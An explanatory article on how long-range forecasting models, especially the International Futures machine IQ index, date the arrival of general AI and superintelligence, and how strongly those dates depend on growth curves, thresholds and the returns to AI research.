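# Modelling the transition to superintelligence in long-range forecasts, and how much the results depend on growth assumptions

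## Long-range models, human-level AI and superintelligence

Long-range forecasting models are computer simulations that project populations, economies, energy use and other features of the world several decades ahead. Governments and international organisations use them to compare policies whose effects take a generation to appear. A few of these models, and some narrower ones from economists and AI researchers, project the progress of artificial intelligence (AI), in some cases past human ability to superintelligence. Nobody has data on progress beyond human ability, so the projected dates follow from a few growth rates that the modeller chooses and the equations applied to them.

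An integrated model links several systems so that a change in one can affect the others. More schooling, for example, changes the workforce, which changes output and, in turn, energy demand. *Modeling Artificial Intelligence and Exploring its Impact* (Scott, Solórzano and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the largest such models, International Futures, which is free and maintained by the University of Denver. It covers 186 countries and twelve linked systems, including education, finance, health and technology, and runs to 2100. Its base run assumes that present policies continue and leaves out major paradigm shifts and unlikely but momentous events.

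Any model that runs to 2050 or 2100 contains an assumption about AI, whether or not the modeller states it. Productivity growth feeds into most of the model's other quantities, and AI could change it. A modeller who leaves AI out and carries productivity forward from the historical record assumes, in effect, that AI will matter about as much as earlier technologies did. This assumption may do little harm over ten years, but it could determine the result over eighty. Scott and colleagues made their assumption explicit by adding a machine IQ index to the model.

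### Human level and superintelligence

Human-level AI is AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a typical human. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though their thresholds differ. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Superintelligence* (2014, page 26) described an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". His definition doesn't specify a form, so it could cover a network of computers or a robot. Scott and colleagues adopt this definition but caution that it treats superintelligence as one thing, when machines might instead acquire separate superhuman abilities that people cannot yet define or measure.

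Modellers need a more exact threshold than "greatly", and different groups have chosen different ones. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, counts an AI as superintelligent when its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely from Google DeepMind, compares AI with organisations. It requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and to finish perhaps ten times sooner. An AI could meet the first definition but not the second, so two forecasters who agree about AI progress can still give different years for superintelligence.

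Human level is not a sharp line either. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes it as neither a neutral target nor a single threshold, and notes that machines have been superhuman at calculation and information retrieval for decades without anyone considering them general intelligences. Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level AI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current systems already are. AI crosses the range of human ability at different times for different tasks, so a model that gives a single year for the crossing averages over a long, uneven period.

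### Measuring ability beyond the human range

A growth curve needs a vertical axis, and most scales of AI ability take their units from people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, show how much already goes wrong inside the human range. Whether an AI comes out at "human level" depends on the test and on the people who sat it, often a convenient sample of graduates or online workers. They propose to anchor every test to the whole world population. If p is the share of humanity that would answer a question correctly, the difficulty level of the question is

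L = −log_B(p)

where the base B differs between abilities. With B = 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and one in a hundred a question at level 2. The scale makes unlike tests comparable, but it has an end. With about eight billion people alive, a task that exactly one of them could do sits just below level 10, and a task that nobody could do has no level.

Human working time, another common unit, has the same problem. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, times software engineers on a set of tasks and reports an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results on 228 tasks. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's figure instead. They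 also found that equal multiples of the time horizon do not correspond to equal increases in difficulty. Two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Forecasts can also include time horizons, such as a thousand years, that are too long to measure by timing an engineer.

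The tests themselves also depend on people, who write the questions, supply the correct answers and decide which skill each question tests. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that rising AI ability threatens all three. Language models needed only about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Genewein and colleagues call the design of a practical test of general superhuman intelligence an unsolved problem. Testing a single skill is manageable, since chess programs can play one another, but testing generality is hard. They suggest that AI systems could generate the tests, or that evaluators could set open-ended goals such as scientific progress, though feedback on such goals is slow and noisy. For now, a modeller who extends a human-based scale past the best humans is assuming that the scale still works there, as well as that the trend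 continues.

### Three growth curves

A parameter is a number that the modeller sets, such as a doubling time of five years, rather than one the model calculates. A ceiling is the highest capability level AI can reach in a model. On an index with a ceiling of 1,000, AI never scores above 1,000, however long the simulation runs. In the formulas below, x is capability, t is time, x₀ is the starting level, g is a growth rate and K is a ceiling.

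Under exponential growth, capability rises by the same percentage every year, and every doubling takes equally long:

dx/dt = g·x, which gives x(t) = x₀·e^(gt)

Logistic growth starts in the same way and slows as capability nears the ceiling, which produces an S-shaped curve:

dx/dt = g·x·(1 − x/K), which gives x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1)·e^(−gt))

Under hyperbolic growth the growth rate itself rises with capability. With a as a positive constant,

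dx/dt = a·x², which gives x(t) = 1 / (1/x₀ − a·t)

Here each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and x becomes infinite at the finite time t = 1/(a·x₀), which mathematicians call a singularity. AI forecasters usually consider such a curve because AI may speed up AI research, but whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Genewein and colleagues add that in finite systems, frictions normally slow growth long before the singularity, so a curve that begins as a hyperbola also ends up S-shaped.

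A pure hyperbola separates from an exponential quite early. A close relative does not. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) considers growth rates that change in a straight line with size:

(1/x)·dx/dt = g + a·x

If a is zero, growth is exponential. A negative a gives the logistic curve, with its ceiling at g/|a|. A positive a gives what the paper calls pseudo-hyperbolic growth, which looks exponential while x is small but reaches infinity at a fixed date. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) found that a pseudo-hyperbolic curve fits world population well from 3000 BCE to 1700 CE, though population never became infinite as the curve implies.

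Early data can reveal little about a, as an invented index of AI capability shows. Suppose the index stood at 1 in 2000 and at first doubled every five years. In the columns below, a is zero for exponential growth, −g/1,000 for logistic growth (with a ceiling of 1,000) and +g/1,000 for hyperbolic growth.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic (exponential start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
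| 2010 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2020 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 16.2 |
| 2025 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| 2035 | 114 | 128 | 147 |
| 2045 | 339 | 512 | 1,047 |
| 2050 | 506 | 1,024 | infinite since late 2049 |
| 2100 | 999 | 1,048,576 | – |

Up to 2025 the three columns stay within about 3% of the exponential, because the term a·x is still much smaller than g. No existing measure of AI ability is precise enough to separate them. If human-level AI is set at 100 and superintelligence at 10,000, both arbitrary marks, all three curves reach human level between mid-2032 and early 2034. The hyperbolic curve reaches superintelligence in 2049 and the exponential in 2066. The logistic curve never reaches it, but only because its ceiling is below 10,000. With a ceiling of 100,000, the logistic curve fits the early data even better and reaches superintelligence in 2067.

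Standard checks can distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth. Exponential data form a straight line on a logarithmic chart, while for hyperbolic data the reciprocals, 1/x, fall along a straight line. According to *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures*, both checks require good data over a sufficiently large range. In the example, the data cover that range only after the point when a forecast would have been useful.

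One real dispute of this kind concerns METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, fitted an exponential to twelve leading models. The curve accounted for at least 96% of the variation, while straight lines and hyperbolas fitted poorly. The paper also acknowledges that a double exponential, which bends upwards, is indistinguishable from an exponential when its extra term is small. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to fifteen models released up to November 2025 and found that growth had begun to slow in June of that year. Their curve had a far smaller squared error than METR's, but the two fits minimise different quantities, so the comparison is little help in deciding which curve is better. They accept that data alone cannot rule out either shape.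 METR has since extended its series to Claude Mythos, in May 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian, who recomputed it, still describe the rise as exponential. That is evidence against a slowdown from mid-2025, but not against one that starts later.

Even forecasts that agree on the endpoint can differ widely in the years before it, depending on the growth curve they assume. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) makes several curves pass through 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and one billion in 2050, then compares them with a Morgan Stanley scenario for the years between. The exponential typically misses the scenario by a factor of about seven and the logistic by a factor of about 1.6. The comparison shows how much the curves differ between fixed endpoints, but not which is right, because the scenario is itself a projection.

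### From one date to a range of dates

A forecast such as "superintelligence in 2066" is a point estimate, a single value given without a range or the assumptions behind it. Genewein and colleagues warn that under exponential or hyperbolic growth, the margins of error widen so fast that even a mean or median forecast may be of little use for making decisions. Forecasters can provide more than a single number in several ways.

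A scenario is a run of the model under a stated set of assumptions, for example that AI advances at twice the base pace. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when the modeller changes a parameter. In the exponential column above, a doubling time of four years from 2025 onwards brings superintelligence forward from 2066 to 2058, and one of six years delays it to 2074. Results can change much more when a model multiplies several rates together. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) from three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Over a decade, this rounding makes the total about three times smaller. They also cite an estimate of 6 for algorithms, and using 6 instead of 3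 makes the ten-year total about a thousand times larger.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the modeller runs the model many times, drawing the parameters from probability distributions, and reports the spread of results. If the doubling time after 2025 is equally likely to be anywhere between four and six years, the middle 80% of runs in the exponential example reach superintelligence between 2059 and 2073. The spread is only as reliable as the distributions. The AI Futures Project, which runs such simulations, states that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

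None of those runs gives 2049 or "never", because they all use the exponential equation. Uncertainty about which equations are right, rather than about the numbers in them, is called structural uncertainty, and a modeller can explore it only by running different equations and comparing the results. It can matter more than new evidence. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in 2025, its median date for the full automation of coding became three to five years later than before, and the group attributed more of the change in its views to the new modelling than to new data.

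## International Futures: a machine IQ index projected to 2100

The AI module in International Futures runs from 2015 to 2100. It treats AI as one worldwide technology, although the rest of the model works country by country. Scott and colleagues built the module from three variables. AITASK scores six kinds of narrow AI, meaning systems that perform one type of task, from 0 (no development) to 10 (full development). AITASKGR is the yearly growth rate of each score. AIMACHIQ is the machine IQ index, which tracks AI from the first general systems to superintelligence. Superintelligence is the last stage the module calculates, so its projected date depends on the starting scores, the growth rates, the rule that turns narrow AI into general AI, and the conversion into IQ.

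### Six scores for narrow AI

No standard data series on AI progress existed in 2017, so Scott and colleagues scored each technology themselves, using benchmark results, media reports, market research, government analyses and journal articles. The table gives their scores for 2015, their description of a score of 10 and the dates in the base case.

| Technology | 2015 score | What a score of 10 requires | Base case |
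|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 | Learns almost any task as well as a human, from far less data than in 2017 | No date given |
| Computer vision | 3 | Sees as well as a human and is hard to fool | 9–10 around 2040 |
| Natural language processing | 2 | Transcribes and translates with about 95% accuracy and converses on unfamiliar topics | 9–10 around 2050 |
| Internet of Things | 2 | Networked devices run smart cities, with privacy concerns settled | 9 around 2038 |
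| Robotics | 1 | Handles a wide range of tasks without preparation | 9–10 around 2050 |
| Reasoning, planning and decision-making | 1 | Matches humans in reasoning, planning, language, vision and decisions | 5 around 2040 |

The scores depend heavily on judgement. In the ImageNet competition, where programs classify photographs, error rates fell from 28.2% to 6.7% between 2010 and 2015. Microsoft then reported an error rate of 4.94%, slightly better than the human rate of 5.1%. Scott and colleagues gave computer vision only 3, because tiny changes to an image could make a program mistake a squirrel for a fox. Microsoft's transcription system got 5.9% of words wrong in 2016, close to the 95% accuracy described for a score of 10. But language processing scored only 2, because programs could not follow meaning or hold a conversation. Another analyst could have defended a 5 in either case. The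 paper lists robotics as 1 in the summary table and the text, but as 2 in a heading.

The Internet of Things, the network of sensors, phones and machines that exchange data online, fits the list poorly. A score of 10 describes a society with smart roads, efficient energy use and settled rules on privacy. These depend on adoption and regulation, and a very capable AI could exist without them.

Scott and colleagues estimated the growth rates from benchmark results, research output, and each technology's complexity, market size and expected market growth, but they do not report the rates. The market forecasts they cite imply growth of about 35% a year for machine learning and 31% for computer vision, but only 17% for robotics and 16% for language processing. Robotics and language processing also mature about ten years later than computer vision in the base case. Market growth is weak evidence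 of improving ability, because sales can rise for years without much improvement in what the products can do.

The published dates allow a rough reconstruction of the missing rates. Each growth rate falls as its score nears 10, which suggests a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10. On that assumption, the rate g is about 16% a year for the Internet of Things, 13% for robotics, 12% for computer vision, 10% for language processing and 9% for reasoning. This order matches the published statement that reasoning grows slowest.

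### When narrow AI becomes general

Scott and colleagues expect general AI to emerge once the narrow technologies have matured and developers have integrated them. In their model, general AI arrives when the reasoning score reaches 5 and each of the other five scores reaches 10. Reasoning has a lower threshold, but they treat it as the bottleneck because slow progress there delays general AI however fast the other technologies advance.

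The base case does not follow this rule. Reasoning reaches 5 in about 2040, which is the paper's earliest date for general AI. But robotics and language processing do not reach 9 or 10 until about 2050, so under the rule general AI would arrive in 2050 or later. Scores might never reach exactly 10, because growth fades as they approach it. The paper's summary instead requires all six scores to approach 10, which would take longer still. Elsewhere, the paper requires only a reasoning score of 5, and this is the only version that fits the 2040 date.

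The reasoning score therefore determines when general AI arrives in the forecast, and it has the least evidence behind it. Scott and colleagues gave reasoning a starting score of 1. They describe it as a "spillover category" and cite only one application, software that helps to prove and check mathematical theorems. On the logistic reconstruction, a starting score of 2 with the same growth rate would bring general AI forward by nine years, from 2040 to 2031.

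### The machine IQ curve

General AI first appears at a machine IQ of 55 to 60, which Scott and colleagues compare to a human of very low intelligence. Human-level AI corresponds to a machine IQ of 90 to 110, the usual range for average human intelligence. The index then rises with the reasoning score and levels off towards 200 as reasoning nears 10. They call a machine superintelligent at 180 to 200.

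| Machine IQ | Human comparison | Base-case year | Average pace since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–60 | Very low intelligence | about 2040 | – |
| 90–110 | Average intelligence | 2046–2050 | about 5 points a year |
| 144 | High intelligence | 2055–2057 | 5 to 7 points a year |
| about 180 | Highest reported scores | about 2090 | about 1 point a year |

The index climbs at a fairly steady pace through the human range and then slows to about a fifth of that pace. The index takes roughly 16 years to go from general AI to an IQ of 144, and another 34 to gain the last 36 points.

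The paper predicts that general AI will start positive feedback, in which more investment, know-how and public interest lead to superintelligence. The module, as described, has no term for such feedback. Machine IQ depends on the reasoning score, which grows at a preset rate, and a higher machine IQ does not make the score grow faster. The predicted growth resembles the hyperbolic curve in the previous section, while the growth the module calculates is close to the logistic curve.

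The paper does not print the formula that converts reasoning into machine IQ. A simple guess reproduces most of the dates. Let R be the reasoning score, and let machine IQ rise in a straight line from 60 at R = 5 to 200 at R = 10:

IQ = 60 + 28·(R − 5)

If R follows the logistic curve from the reconstruction, machine IQ reaches 107 in 2048 and 145 in 2056, close to the authors' milestones. But it reaches 180 in 2069, twenty-one years before their date. The two curves are close through the human range but reach superintelligence two decades apart, because the date at which a curve nears its ceiling depends on exactly how it flattens.

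The threshold matters for the same reason. If machine IQ rises one point a year, lowering the threshold from 180 to 170 would bring superintelligence forward by about a decade, and raising it to 190 would delay it to about 2100 or beyond. The ceiling is uncertain because Scott and colleagues set it at 200 when they define the index, but in a later scenario they describe AI as converging towards 180. If the ceiling is close to 180, machine IQ could approach the threshold for decades without crossing it.

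Changing the growth rate shifts the arrival of superintelligence more than that of general AI, because the change has more time to accumulate. If g for reasoning is one percentage point higher than in the reconstruction, general AI arrives in 2037 instead of 2040. If the rest of the path shortens in proportion, superintelligence arrives in 2082 instead of 2090. With g one point lower, the dates are 2043 and about 2100.

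### IQ as a scale for machines

An IQ score shows how rare a person's performance is compared with other people's. Test designers set the average at 100 and usually the standard deviation at 15. If scores follow a normal curve, about one person in 600 scores 144 or more, and about one in 21 million scores at least 180, which is nearly 400 people in a world of eight billion. Only one person in 76 billion would score 200 or more. The highest expected score among everyone alive is about 195, so the top of the machine index is above any score expected of a living person. Real tests cannot confirm that the normal curve holds at such extremes, which makes the highest scores even less certain.

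Scott and colleagues chose a threshold of 180 to 200 because it corresponds to some of the highest IQs reported for humans. They mention Marilyn vos Savant, with a recorded IQ of 228, and Stephen Hawking, with about 160. An AI at 180 would match a few exceptional people but, on those figures, score below vos Savant. This threshold is much weaker than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which the paper adopts, so the date of about 2090 is better read as the date when AI reaches the IQ of a top human.

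IQ measures how rare a level of ability is, so one point does not stand for a fixed amount of ability. The slowdown after 2056 therefore partly reflects the choice of scale. It is milder on Romero and colleagues' population scale, where each level is ten times rarer than the one below. On that scale, the base case gains about 0.31 levels a year between 2048 and 2056 and 0.13 levels a year after that. The pace falls by a little over half, compared with four-fifths on the IQ scale. Neither scale measures how much more an AI can do at a higher score.

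IQ is useful for people because someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. Machines need not show this pattern. Scott and colleagues describe ANALOGY, a 1960s program that tackled the geometric questions found in IQ tests but had no general intelligence. They also review several tests for general AI, including whether a machine can enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee, or earn a university degree. The index uses none of them. The module calculates machine IQ from the reasoning score, with no measured machine IQ to check the result against.

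The reasoning scale also contradicts the IQ scale. Scott and colleagues define a reasoning score of 10 as a generally intelligent machine on a par with humans, and they describe AI as becoming as capable as the average human while the score approaches 10. But a score of 10 also produces a machine IQ near 200, which they call superintelligence. If 10 means parity with humans, machine IQ should end up near 100 and the module does not forecast superintelligence. The description of the reasoning scale is wrong if 10 instead means a level far above human. The published dates fit this second reading better, because machine IQ passes the average human range in the late 2040s, when the straight-line formula puts reasoning between 6 and 7.

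### Multipliers and four scenarios

Users can change the forecast with two multipliers. The parameter aitaskm adjusts the growth of the narrow technologies, and aimachiqm adjusts the growth of general AI and superintelligence. Both equal 1 in the base case, and users can change them by up to 1,000% in either direction. Scott and colleagues used these parameters to build four scenarios.

| Scenario | Stated pace | General AI | Superintelligence | Machine IQ by 2100 |
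|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | – | about 2040 | about 2090 | 180 or more |
| Accelerated AI | about double | about 2030 | around mid-century | close to 350 |
| Stalled AI | half | about 2051 | not before 2100 | 90–100 |
| Accelerated AI (2) | 50% faster | 2035–2038 | around mid-century | about 180 |
| Stalled AI (2) | 50% slower | mid-2060s | not before 2100 | approaching 150 |

The Accelerated AI and Stalled AI scenarios change both the rate of progress and the level that AI reaches by 2100. The two scenarios marked (2) change only the rate and keep the base case's ceiling. Stalled AI produces general AI about fifteen years earlier than Stalled AI (2), but it ends the century at average human intelligence, while Stalled AI (2) comes close to 150. A policy analyst studying "slow AI" could therefore reach different conclusions about the late century depending on which of the two they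 chose.

Scott and colleagues describe both stalled scenarios as running at half the base-case pace. They do not explain why general AI arrives in about 2051 in one and the mid-2060s in the other. They also leave out the multiplier settings, and their charts for the two pairs come from different builds of the software.

The results of Stalled AI (2) are consistent with halving the growth rate. In the base case, general AI takes 25 years, from 2015 to 2040, so at half the rate it takes 50 years and arrives in 2065. By 2100, AI has progressed as far as it does by 2057 in the base case, when machine IQ is about 145. The 2065 arrival date and the IQ of about 145 both match the paper.

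Stalled AI looks more like a base case in which the software halves the machine IQ score itself. The halved score reaches 60, the level of general AI, shortly after 2050, when the full score reaches 120, and it is between 90 and 100 in 2100. Doubling the score matches Accelerated AI about as well. The doubled score reaches 180 in about 2046, when the base case reaches 90, and it is 360 or more in 2100. The paper reports that Accelerated AI reaches 180 "midway through the current century" and ends the century close to 350.

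Turner, Neill and colleagues (2024) explain in *Guide to Scenario Analysis in International Futures (IFs)* that a multiplier normally acts after the model has solved an equation, and multiplies the result. They call changing a result directly the "brute force" method. It is easy to use and keeps the model stable, but they note that changing one of the causes is often more realistic. If aimachiqm is a multiplier of this kind, it rescales machine IQ without changing how fast AI research advances, although the 2017 paper describes it as an adjustment to growth.

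This explanation is an inference from the numbers, and Accelerated AI (2) doesn't fit it. At one and a half times the base rate, general AI would arrive in about 2032 and superintelligence in 2065. The paper puts general AI later, at 2035 to 2038, and superintelligence earlier, at mid-century. Resolving this discrepancy would require the scenario's settings.

Across the scenarios, general AI arrives between 2030 and the mid-2060s, and superintelligence arrives between mid-century and some point after 2100. Scott and colleagues attach no probabilities to these dates. The range also leaves out most structural uncertainty, because no scenario includes the feedback they expect, in which more capable AI speeds up progress.

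### The forecast and the expert survey

Scott and colleagues describe their results as generally in line with earlier expert forecasts. One survey on their list, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), also asked about the step from human level to superintelligence. The questionnaire, sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013, defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents had to assume that such AI would exist at some point, then give the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of its arrival.

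| Group | Responses | Median probability within 2 years | Median probability within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

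The forecast and the survey give similar dates for the arrival of general AI. The base case produces general AI in 2040, the year by which the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence. However, a machine with an IQ of 60 could not do most professions as well as a typical human, so the closer match to the survey's definition is average human intelligence, which the base case reaches in 2046 to 2050. Prevailing forecasts have since moved earlier, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the central estimates of prediction markets and compute-based models in the 2030s.

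The base case agrees much less well with the survey on the transition to superintelligence. It takes 40 to 44 years to go from average human intelligence to a machine IQ of 180, or 50 years if the count starts at general AI. The median respondent gave a 75% chance that the transition would take no more than 30 years, so the base case falls in the remaining 25%. If the transition is equally likely in each year until it happens, a 75% chance within 30 years implies a 50% chance within 15 years and only about a one-in-seven chance of taking longer than 42 years. The same assumption gives a 9% chance within two years, close to the survey's 10%.

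Accelerated AI, with roughly 20 years between general AI and superintelligence, fits the survey better than the base case does. Survey respondents considered machines that greatly surpass every human, whereas 180 on the machine index only matches the highest human scores. The base case would therefore take even longer to meet the survey's threshold, and its ceiling might prevent it from ever reaching it.

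The overall median of 75% depends on who answered. Participants in the conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 72 of the 170 responses and had a median of 90%, while the other groups had medians of 50% to 60%. The mean for all respondents was 62%. The most cited authors' median of 50% is closest to the base case, but it still implies a faster transition.

Who replied may also have biased the survey. Müller and Bostrom quote the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who refused to take part because he considered the questionnaire biased. They pressed 28 other non-respondents and received three more answers, which did not suggest that non-respondents expected later dates, but they acknowledge that three answers are too few to settle the matter. They say they wanted to find out what experts believed, rather than obtain well-founded predictions. Agreement with the survey would therefore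 show that Scott and colleagues shared a common opinion in the field, which is weak evidence that their growth rates are right.

### Links to the rest of the model

International Futures is an integrated model, but Scott and colleagues state that its AI indices had no forward linkages in 2017, meaning that they did not feed into the model's other systems. Machine IQ passed 180 in about 2090 without changing output, employment, trade or energy use in the model, so the Accelerated AI and Stalled AI scenarios gave the same world economy.

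The paper describes no influence in the other direction either. It reviews hardware, software, cloud computing, investment and internet access as drivers of AI, but in the module these affect AI only through the growth rates the authors chose. If a user raises education spending or cuts economic growth, the dates for AI stay the same.

Scott and colleagues planned to connect the module to productivity, labour and international trade through elasticities that users could adjust. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The choice of elasticities would have mattered, because the estimates they collected vary widely. One forecast had automation raising global productivity by 0.8% to 1.4% a year. Over 75 years, 0.8% a year makes productivity 82% higher, and 1.4% makes it 184% higher. Estimates of jobs at risk differed even more, from 47% in the United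 States in one study to an average of 9% across rich countries in another, which looked at the separate tasks within each job. Linking AI to the economy would therefore have added more uncertain parameters to the forecast.

Later documents contain no evidence that the links exist. The journal version, Scott and colleagues' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the 2017 report's dates and leaves the effects on productivity, labour, trade and energy to future work. The Pardee Center, which maintains the model, calls the original report exploratory in an undated notice, *Pardee Explores Methods for Forecasting Artificial Intelligence*, and promises to keep developing its AI forecasts. The 2024 guide by Turner and colleagues has chapters on ten modules, from demographics to international politics, but none on AI. The center's *Model Documentation* lists technical papers, with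 entries up to November 2025, but none on an AI module. These gaps suggest, but do not prove, that the AI indices are still not connected to the rest of the model.

According to IAMC's *Technological change*, a description hosted by a consortium of modelling groups, each country's productivity growth in the model starts from three parts: growth in the leading economy, catching up by poorer countries and a factor that the user can set. Human, social, physical and knowledge capital then raise or lower it. A user who expects AI to transform the economy can increase the adjustable factor, but the user has to assume the size and timing of the effect, which the machine IQ index does not influence.

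## Growth theory: when self-improvement speeds up or slows down

The machine IQ index in International Futures rises at a preset rate, regardless of how much AI contributes to its own development. An equation from growth theory, the branch of economics that studies long-run growth in output and technology, can include this contribution. The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe productivity in whole economies, and researchers have since applied it to software. In this equation, whether a loop of AI improving AI speeds up depends mainly on one number, the returns to research.

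### The condition for acceleration

Let S be software efficiency. If S doubles, developers need half as much computing power to reach the same level of AI capability. Let E be research effort. Then

dS/dt = k·E^λ·S^(1−β)

The constant k is the basic productivity of research. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress at any one time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is lower, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

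The returns to research are r = λ/β. If research effort grows at a constant percentage rate, software efficiency eventually grows r times as fast, so efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of E, with any constant absorbed into k, gives

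(1/S)·dS/dt = k·S^(λ−β) = k·S^(β(r−1))

The growth rate rises as software improves if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, r = 1 gives exponential growth and r = 2 gives the pure hyperbola dx/dt = a·x². The table assumes that β is 1 and the first doubling takes one year.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
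| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Years to 5 doublings (32 times) | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
| Years to 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| Years to 20 doublings (about 1 million times) | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |
| Length of the 20th doubling | 26 days | 1 year | 14 years |

The three cases are less than three years apart after five doublings, but almost a century apart after twenty. The curve reaches its singularity after 7.7 years at r = 1.2 and after 73 years at r = 1.02.

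The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and β determines how sharply. At r = 1.2, twenty doublings take 11 years if β is 0.5 and 4 years if β is 2. At r = 0.8, they take 42 years if β is 0.5 and about 800 years if β is 2. The constant k sets the timescale. If the first doubling takes six months instead of a year, every time in the table halves, but r stays the same. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a similar model, in which higher baseline productivity speeds up progress without making it self-amplifying. Rapid progress is therefore not evidence that r is above 1.

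### Estimates of the returns to research

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated r for five kinds of software and for the US economy. The table below gives 90% intervals, except in the last two rows, which give standard errors.

| Field | Period | Measure of research effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
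| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Stockfish, a chess engine | 2013–2024 | Tests run per day | 0.83 | ± 0.15 |
| US productivity | 1948–2014 | Number of researchers | 0.25 | ± 0.06 |

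In four of the five software fields, the central estimate is above 1, but SAT solvers are the only field whose range excludes values below 1. These estimates leave the pace of growth very uncertain. For computer vision, with β = 1 and a first doubling of one year, twenty doublings take about 83 years at the bottom of the range and 19 months at the top.

The evidence behind the first four rows is thin. For each field, Erdil and colleagues measured progress only by its average doubling time over the whole period, which they combined with deliberately vague starting assumptions about λ and β. They warn that the results depend on which researchers count as working on the problem. For Stockfish, they had 255 efficiency measurements, enough to fit the equation properly.

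Stockfish also shows that dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, a common shortcut for estimating r, can mislead. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so the shortcut gives r = 2.4. The full method gives 0.83, which is on the other side of the threshold. The shortcut is reliable only when both efficiency and effort have settled into steady exponential growth.

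In the US data, productivity and the number of researchers rose together so closely that 67 years of data contain about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ is zero, meaning that the measured research had no effect on productivity. Their estimate of 0.25 assumes that it had some effect. Even where the data identify r, they may provide little information about β, and therefore about how sharply progress would speed up or slow down.

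All these estimates also describe research by people, who often had growing amounts of computing power for their experiments. If the extra computing power caused part of the progress, crediting all the progress to researchers may overstate r. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) nevertheless interpret the evidence on AI algorithms as suggesting that feedback could overcome diminishing returns without additional chips.

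### The strength of present feedback

AI does not yet do all AI research, so effort does not rise one-for-one with software efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore divide the loop into three parts. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff and training compute, and show that it requires

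r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on capability) > 1

Both effects are elasticities. When AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles the effort, the last two terms multiply to 1, so the condition is again r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI test results into one score. Past models gained about 4.5 ECI points for each doubling of training compute, and the calculation assumes that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. On these figures, acceleration sustains itself if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

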